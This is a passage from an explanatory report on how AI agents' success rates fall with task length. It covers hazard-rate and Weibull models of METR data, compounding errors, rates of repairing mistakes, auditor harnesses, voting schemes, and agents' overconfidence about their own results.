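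The second figure follows almost exactly from the simple rule. At every step, repair is five times as likely as irreversible failure, so the agent eventually repairs five out of six mistakes. The chance that a step introduces a mistake that is never repaired is then 0.5%, not 3%, and 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 61%. So the rule can allow for recovery, as long as p is the chance that a step introduces no such mistake. It is much harder to know whether p stays the same throughout a task and across different tasks.

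### A constant rate of failure

The number of critical steps in a task is often unclear. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord avoided this problem by measuring length in human task time, as METR does. He proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

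With a constant hazard rate, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the same curve as for radioactive decay, so h works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

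The formula is another form of pⁿ. If we cut a task into n equal pieces, the chance of getting through each piece is p = 2^(−t/(nh)), so pⁿ = S(t). The result is the same for six ten-minute pieces as for sixty one-minute ones, so we don't need to decide what counts as a step.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322h

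The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, since three stretches with an 80% chance of success each have a combined chance of 0.8³, or 51%. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

Ord compared this with METR's first published results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. He also plotted his curve over METR's results for six models. Overall it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, although it has only one adjustable number and the logistic curve has two. He called the evidence suggestive and did not run a formal statistical comparison.

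A constant hazard rate fitted the human results less well. METR's testers succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the testers differed in ability, which could produce the same pattern.

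If the model were right, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon did. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, using the seven-month doubling time METR had found. With the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, the delay would be about 22 months.

The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) adds that if the horizons at every success rate double together as agents improve, the whole curve keeps its shape and stretches to twice its length. With a constant hazard rate, this means the hazard rate has halved. METR had found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days, which fits this pattern.

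Later results fitted a constant failure rate less well. Under Ord's model, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR has reported both horizons for five AI models from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, and their 50% horizons were between 4 and 10.7 times as long as their 80% horizons. All five ratios are above 3.1, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change with length. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

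S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has completed the early part of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and typically about 0.6. When k is 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles, and the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon. That ratio is well within the range of METR's results.

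On 4 February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He was persuaded because k, the extra adjustable number in the new curve, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Agents therefore do better than he had expected on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

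Newer models had much lower hazard rates, but k changed little from one model to the next. It was significantly lower for people, at about 0.37. Suppose an agent and a person both have a 50% chance of completing tasks of a certain length. On tasks ten times as long, these values of k give the agent a 6% chance and the person a 20% chance. On tasks a tenth as long, the agent has an 84% chance and the person a 74% chance.

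The value of k for any one model is very uncertain. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was so long compared with its 80% horizon. But Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and thought there might be too little data on individual models.

### How the rate can fall when no agent improves

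METR's data cannot show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. The curves use only the length of each task and whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong. Any estimate of the hazard rate in the tenth hour therefore comes from comparing success on ten-hour tasks with success on different, slightly longer tasks.

In a footnote to his original essay, Ord described another way to get the same curve. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time. Each task could then have its own constant hazard rate, while the average rate across all tasks would appear to fall.

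Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The agent's average success rate falls to 50% for tasks that are 5.2 hours long. The last column of the table shows the predictions from a single constant hazard rate with the same 50% horizon.

| Human task time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Single constant rate |
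|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 97% | 84% | 88% |
| 5.2 hours | 16% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 3% | 71% | 37% | 26% |
| 20 hours | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

The average starts below the single-rate curve and ends well above it, as Hamilton found. At one hour, much of the risk comes from the hard tasks. By ten hours, the agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks, so longer tasks can reduce its success only on the easy ones, where the hazard rate is low. Matching the average with a Weibull curve takes a k of about 0.8 at one hour and about 0.5 at 20 hours. Hamilton's typical value of 0.6 lies between the two, even though the agent in this example doesn't become more reliable during a task.

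Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, between a hazard rate averaged over many runs and the hazard rate within one run. The success of a single-attempt plan depends on the rate within that one run. If the plan is a hard task for the agent, the low failure rate on long, easy tasks does not make it more likely to succeed.

Errors in the human task times probably make the curve look flatter too. If METR records a two-hour task as a six-hour one, an agent that completes it will appear to have succeeded at a six-hour task. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) estimated that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that experts' estimates are less accurate. When METR tried to correct for this noise, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon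 rose slightly to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between the two dropped from about 10 to 6, much closer to Ord's 3.1. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but the result suggests that measurement error causes a good part of the apparent fall in this model's hazard rate.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same tasks show that an agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance on each of those tasks, six runs would all have succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶), not two-thirds.

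ShellBench shows the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 62.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task and the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 24% of tasks (0.625³) and in at least one run on 95%. Koc and colleagues observed 48.8% and 75.1%, respectively.

A success rate can also seem to improve when nothing has changed. GPT-6 Astra's first run on a randomly chosen task succeeds 62.5% of the time. The published rates imply that another run succeeds about 86% of the time after one success, about 91% after two successes, and about 23% after one failure. A task with earlier successes is probably one of the easier ones for the agent. The agent cannot have learned from those successes, because each run starts afresh.

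The same effect can occur within a single run, because the parts of a long task often resemble each other. An agent that handles the first part of a database repair is probably good at this kind of repair, so it is more likely to succeed on the second part than its average over all kinds of work suggests. Applying pⁿ to a benchmark average ignores this and makes long tasks that suit the agent look harder than they are.

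The spread in difficulty also makes the term "80% horizon" ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on a forum, distinguishes the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty from the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task drawn at random. The two lengths are equal at 50%, where easy and hard tasks balance. At 80%, the second is shorter because an easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives 21 minutes for a typical task and less than one minute for a random one.

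METR staff disputed the size of this gap in the comments. They said METR's curve already reflects much of the spread, since it uses results from all tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's published ones. He thought the reanalysis had probably mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Whatever the exact numbers, the distinction matters for single-attempt plans, because people may not know beforehand whether a new plan is easy or hard for the agent.

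### Tests with chains of tasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule more directly. It measures 19 models on short subtasks, both separately and in chains of up to 20, to see whether success on a chain matches the product of its subtasks' success rates. The agents attempted each subtask and chain five times. The subtasks take place in simulated online services and include renewing an expired login and correcting a rejected request. The researchers work at Postman, which makes tools for connecting software.

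Agents completed 92.9% of the separate subtasks. Wan and colleagues multiplied each model's success rates on the subtasks in a chain to predict how often it would complete the whole chain. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4%, but the agents completed 74.4%. These figures leave out two of the eleven simulated services with full-length chains, because no model could complete many of the longer chains there.

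Part of the difference comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final answer and the earlier steps it depends on are right, so an agent can skip or fail other subtasks. Successful runs on the longest chains, which had 20 subtasks, typically took only 14 actions. Many of the subtasks were therefore not critical steps, and the rule does not apply to them.

The rest probably comes from uneven difficulty. Agents completed only 4% of the 20-subtask chains in one of the nine services and 18% in another, which implies that they completed about 92% in the other seven. That is nearly the same as their rate on separate subtasks, so the longer chains hurt agents mainly in two services.

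In other results, success falls faster than the simple rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the rule predicts 33.0% (0.758⁴), but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in a mistake once they have made one. Longer tasks must also have a higher chance of a first mistake or a lower chance of repair, because under the simple rule a single unrepaired mistake already fails the task, so later mistakes can't reduce the success rate further.

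Another result in the same paper suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. Those runs failed too early for errors to add up. Qwen3 30B was also not typical. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the rule would predict a fall to about 34% if applied to the average.

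*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average step accuracy within runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. It interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But a hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed, and this average includes steps that agents took after going wrong. The paper also reports that agents rarely recovered from a first error, which typically came about a third of the way through. Accuracy would therefore fall later in the run even if the chance of a first error stayed constant.

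In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent errors are a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. They found departures in both directions. In some studies, failures cluster at one stage of the work, or a run shows signs of trouble before it fails. Neither pattern fits a constant chance of failure. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse and rarely recover. Differences between tasks can't explain this split, because every run involves the same business. Chen, Wang and Qu found no general theory that accounts for all these patterns and no reliable way to predict which runs will collapse.

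### Three curves for one agent

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. A logistic curve with a steepness of 0.595 and a Weibull curve with a k of 0.49 each pass through both points. A constant hazard rate can match only one of them. In this table it matches the 50% horizon, which makes its 80% horizon almost four hours.

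| Human task time | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 20% | 12% |
| 1,200 hours | Practically zero | 6% | 0.15% |
| **99% horizon** | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |

For tasks of one to 24 hours, the logistic and Weibull curves stay within about two percentage points of each other, so telling them apart would take a very large number of runs. For a task of 120 hours, or three working weeks, the logistic curve gives a 20% chance of success and the Weibull curve 12%, while a constant hazard rate gives 0.1%. At 1,200 hours, the logistic estimate is about 40 times the Weibull estimate.

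The three 99% horizons run from 7 seconds to 10 minutes. Ord cites a twentyfold difference between the Weibull and logistic estimates. The difference is smaller here, probably because both curves must pass through the same 80% point. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve, which he finds more plausible in advance, though Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord concludes more broadly that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

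The estimates of a few seconds arise partly because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallow. METR demonstrated the strength of this effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data to show success in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

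METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting its results from the remaining data. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve and METR's usual logistic curve did nearly as well, so this test gives little reason to prefer either of those two over the other.

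METR's two-parameter curve also has to fit short and long tasks with the same slope. As a result, a model can get a lower 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks, as Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limits. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole set contained in early 2026.

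None of the tasks in that set took a person more than 30 hours, so the 120-hour and 1,200-hour estimates are for tasks at least 4 and 40 times as long, respectively, as any METR had tested. The measurements give a fair idea of how often an agent completes tasks that take a person between an hour and a day. They do not show whether its chance of completing a three-week task is closer to one in five or one in a thousand, or whether there is any task length at which it would succeed 99 times out of 100.

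## Why do long runs go wrong, and can agents catch their own mistakes?

Agents often fail long tasks even when they can do every step, partly because an uncorrected mistake makes further mistakes more likely. In a recent test on web and desktop tasks, agents repaired about half of their visible mistakes without help, and separate checkers can catch more. Agents are much worse at predicting whether an attempt will succeed, which matters most when the user gets only one attempt.

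### A test of execution alone

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked knowledge, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which only slips are possible. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the values and add them to a running total. The model didn't have to make a plan, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge it needed.

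Suppose "apple" is worth 12 and "river" is worth −5. If the first turn names "apple" and the second names "river", the correct answers are 12 and then 7. The hundredth turn is no harder than the first, except that the record of earlier turns is longer.

The researchers first tested open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models one word per turn and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

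Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not count against later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on, so the rule for independent steps would have overestimated how far these models could get.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, although most of the smaller ones could already do a single turn almost perfectly. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress looks minor when measured on single steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete half the time from 69 to 693.

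### How one error leads to another

Accuracy might fall because the record gets longer, or because the record contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy drops after 99 correct answers, the length of the record must be responsible. Any further drop when they add errors must come from the errors.

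Both causes mattered for the smaller models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns contained no errors, so greater size largely solved the problem of length. But their accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because language models learn largely by predicting what is most likely to come next in a text, and after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

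The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. Their written reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may be why wrong ones didn't lower their accuracy. Deleting the earlier record helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

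Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six words at once. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which used reasoning, could add 432 and 2,176 words respectively with at least 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it must have got about 99.99% of the individual steps right.

That rate applies to looking up and adding small numbers, which a few lines of code could do perfectly. Real tasks have harder and more varied steps, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so the effect is probably weaker than it was in 2025. But this reasoning does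 not remove an error that the agent has saved in a file and will use again.

### Failures in more realistic tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called HORIZON to study how agents fail as tasks get longer. They started with short tasks that agents could solve, then lengthened them by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, using GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

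As tasks got longer, success rates usually fell slowly at first and then sharply, but the sharp fall came at different lengths in different settings. It was steepest for the robot arms, where GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% on progressively longer ones. For comparison, an agent with a 92.6% chance of completing each of four independent tasks would complete all four 74% of the time. The robot figures are imprecise, since they are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each is based on nine tasks with three runs per task.

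The robot tests also gave the agent no chance to recover. The agent wrote the whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not see that a block had fallen and pick it up again. This may explain much of the steep decline.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misreading the environment | A command fails, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
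| Misunderstanding the instruction | Told to use the bowl of a different colour, the agent uses the matching one |
| Bad planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Building on earlier errors | An early table omits a filter, which inflates every later result |
| Running out of memory | Early observations no longer fit in the text the model can read |
| Forgetting | The agent deletes a protected file, although the instruction not to is still in its record |
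| False assumption | The agent invents a database column that does not exist |

The first four types, which arise while the agent carries out the task, made up 72.5% of failures. The researchers attribute the other 27.5% to the agent's design, which accounts for the remaining three types. They found that planning and memory problems mattered more as tasks grew longer.

These shares are rough, because one run can show several types of failure and the types are hard to tell apart. When two experts labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The language model's agreement with one expert was 0.84. Both agents are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may have a different mix of failures.

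Some planning errors are worse than others because they remove the agent's means of recovering from later failures. Once the agent has deleted the backup, it can't repair a failed data transfer, although the same failure would have been a minor setback an hour earlier.

### How much repair helps

Suppose that each step goes wrong with chance e, and that the agent repairs a mistake with chance c before it ruins the task. The chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake is then e(1 − c), and the chance of getting through n steps is

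(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If 1% of steps go wrong, repairing 90% of the mistakes raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from about 0.004% to 37%. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% would have the same effect.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Steps that leave a lasting mistake | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 19% | 0.81% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 52% | 0.48% | 62% | 0.8% |
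| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The 19% and 52% rows combine repair rates from experiments with the same assumed error rate of 1%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 18.7% of its faulty steps on two sets of tool-use tasks. The model repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained errors.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 mistakes. The agents repaired 725 of them (52%), often within a few steps, and more capable models did better. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the airport code "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem one step later and soon reopened the airline's site.

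The three models each repaired between 46% and 66% of their mistakes on desktop tasks, and GPT-5 repaired 33% on web tasks. The web rate may be too low, because the records had no screenshots and the researchers counted a repair only if they found evidence of it. They may have missed some mistakes for the same reason. Agents are less likely to repair mistakes that are hard to see, so the true share of repaired mistakes could also be lower than 52%.

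In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent resolved the problem without any sign of having noticed it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product.

Duan and colleagues also report that repairing one mistake can help an agent recover from later mistakes of the same type. This is consistent with the self-conditioning result, in which the earlier errors stayed uncorrected. But the finding may only reflect differences between runs, since an agent that can undo one wrong click can probably undo another.

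The formula treats all mistakes as equally repairable, which they aren't. To repair a mistake, an agent has to notice it, still be able to undo it, and then make a correction that works. If each of these has a 95% chance, the agent repairs 86% of its mistakes, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps is 24%. If it misses one mistake in five, it can repair at most 80%, however good its corrections are. The formula also leaves out repairs that cause new damage.

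### Checking finished work

Agents notice their mistakes more easily when they have outside evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Agents usually have some feedback, such as error messages and test results, but they don't always interpret it correctly.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured how well models can recognise a successful run. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times, then asked several models to read the records and choose the attempt at each task that was most likely to have succeeded. A random choice would have been right 42.0% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have been right only 85.0% of the time, because all 32 attempts at some tasks had failed. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models,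 reached 64.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2% when judging its own attempts.

On a task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of its 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. The judges in this experiment could only read the records. A judge that ran its own tests would probably do better.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into the run. The harness divides the work among three agents. A manager chooses the next subtask, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the resulting files and screens but cannot change them. The manager marks a subtask as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it, whatever the executor reports.

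The researchers compared this harness with Claude Code, using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in both.

| Test | Ordinary harness | With manager and auditor | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (mixed graphical and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 60% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 25% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 6% |

The auditor may not account for all of the improvement. The harness also gives the executor a fresh record for each subtask, which should reduce forgetting and self-conditioning, and the headline results don't separate this effect from the auditor's. All the checking takes place within one run, so the results do show that a different harness can greatly improve first-attempt success with the same model. However, an auditor that inspects the result of an action can report a deleted file but can't restore it.

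### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme example of error correction so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

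Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

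If a single answer is right with chance p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins on about one move in a billion. The system then has a 99.9% chance of getting every move right. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 mistakes. If the model were right only 99% of the time, a three-vote lead would give a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a four-vote lead would give 99%. Requiring a slightly larger lead therefore makes up for a much less accurate model.

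The system solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total. Most moves needed few extra votes, although one took 18 rounds.

The method worked because people already knew how to divide the puzzle into small steps. Every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model didn't have to plan. A few lines of text described the whole position, so no call needed the earlier history. Each move had exactly one right answer under that strategy, so a program could count matching votes. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand, because they knew the correct move at every point.

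Most real projects have none of these features. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their main experiment tests only the first. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide the problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Negotiation would be much harder to divide, because many replies could be reasonable and each depends on the whole conversation.

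Voting also fails when the calls tend to make the same mistake, because more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. In the puzzle, errors were mostly independent. When the researchers tested the same 10,000 moves twice, no move was wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates than others for no obvious reason, and discarding suspicious answers helped with these. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single unusually difficult step could ruin a long task.

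Agents can vote before taking an action, even an irreversible one. Voting protects against random slips in choosing the action, but it doesn't help if every voter is wrong about what the action will do.

### How a certain check hides failed attempts

AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, and some of the proofs are written so that the program Lean can check them line by line. This checking takes little effort. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, although people still have to confirm that it expresses the theorem they meant. A failed proof changes nothing outside the computer, so the system can simply try again.

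Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. The public sees the correct proof but none of the failures.

The check has to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose it accepts every correct proof but also 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 would be correct, but the check would also accept 495 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so only 17% of the accepted proofs would be right. That share would rise to 99% if the check accepted only one in 10,000 incorrect proofs. The judges in *Blind Spots* were far less accurate than that.

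First-attempt success rates on software tasks include similar hidden retries, because an agent can run and rewrite a program many times before handing it in. This is one reason these rates are a poor guide to how well agents do work they can't test first.

An agent has no equivalent check for an irreversible action, because the outcome doesn't exist until the agent acts. It can check some conditions beforehand, such as the address on a message or the amount of a payment. It can also rehearse on a copy or in a simulation but, as with the Mars Observer, a rehearsal reveals only the problems that the copy or simulation reproduces.

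In the recovery formula, c is zero for a mistake that the agent cannot undo. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 reversible steps. If 100 of those steps are irreversible, its chance falls to 15% (0.999⁹⁰⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent can improve its odds by choosing a plan with fewer irreversible steps or by taking extra care over them, but only if it can identify them.

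### The same task with different results

An agent that can't check an outcome in advance would still benefit from knowing its odds of success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) studied how predictable agents are. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They ran 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each.

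They measured an agent's consistency on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give only 0.04. The score therefore measures whether results repeat, not whether they are good. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task would average about 0.23 over five runs.

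Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both tests. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can find more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Where possible, the researchers turned off the usual randomness in the models' outputs, so results may vary more in ordinary use.

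The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, how well agents cope with changed conditions, and how well they judge their own success. Over about two years, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose on both. Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

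In these results, newer agents are more accurate and therefore more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it is still hard to know which attempts will fail. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from two tests with one harness each.

### Do agents know when they will fail?

A forecast can be accurate on average and still be useless for a particular task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and always predicts a 60% chance of success. Its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning they match its overall success rate, but they don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the ones it will fail. Researchers measure discrimination, the ability to tell the two apart, as the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

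Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished a task. Calibration, or how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks can learn to report about 70% confidence without getting better at identifying which tasks it failed.

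*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts before, during and after 100 difficult software tasks from a separate agent that used the same model as the agent doing the work. The forecasting agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the run | Discrimination before the run | Discrimination after the run |
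|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident. They also seemed to forecast slightly better before seeing a solution than after, although the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the forecasting agent first estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing the proposed change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

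Asking the agent to look for bugs instead of confirming that the work was correct reduced its overconfidence. Among failed attempts, the share it had rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the change lowered forecasts for good and bad solutions equally, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

Having several models vote would not have helped much either, because they tended to make the same errors. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

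Some of this overconfidence may come from faulty tests. When Rabanser and colleagues left out τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, agents' calibration improved, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Forecasts during a run and in newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts of success become more accurate as an agent gets further into a task. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by nearly as much in runs that failed as in runs that succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that confidence on long web searches predicted success poorly until close to the end. Halfway through, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had an average confidence of 77%, but it succeeded in only 31% of runs.

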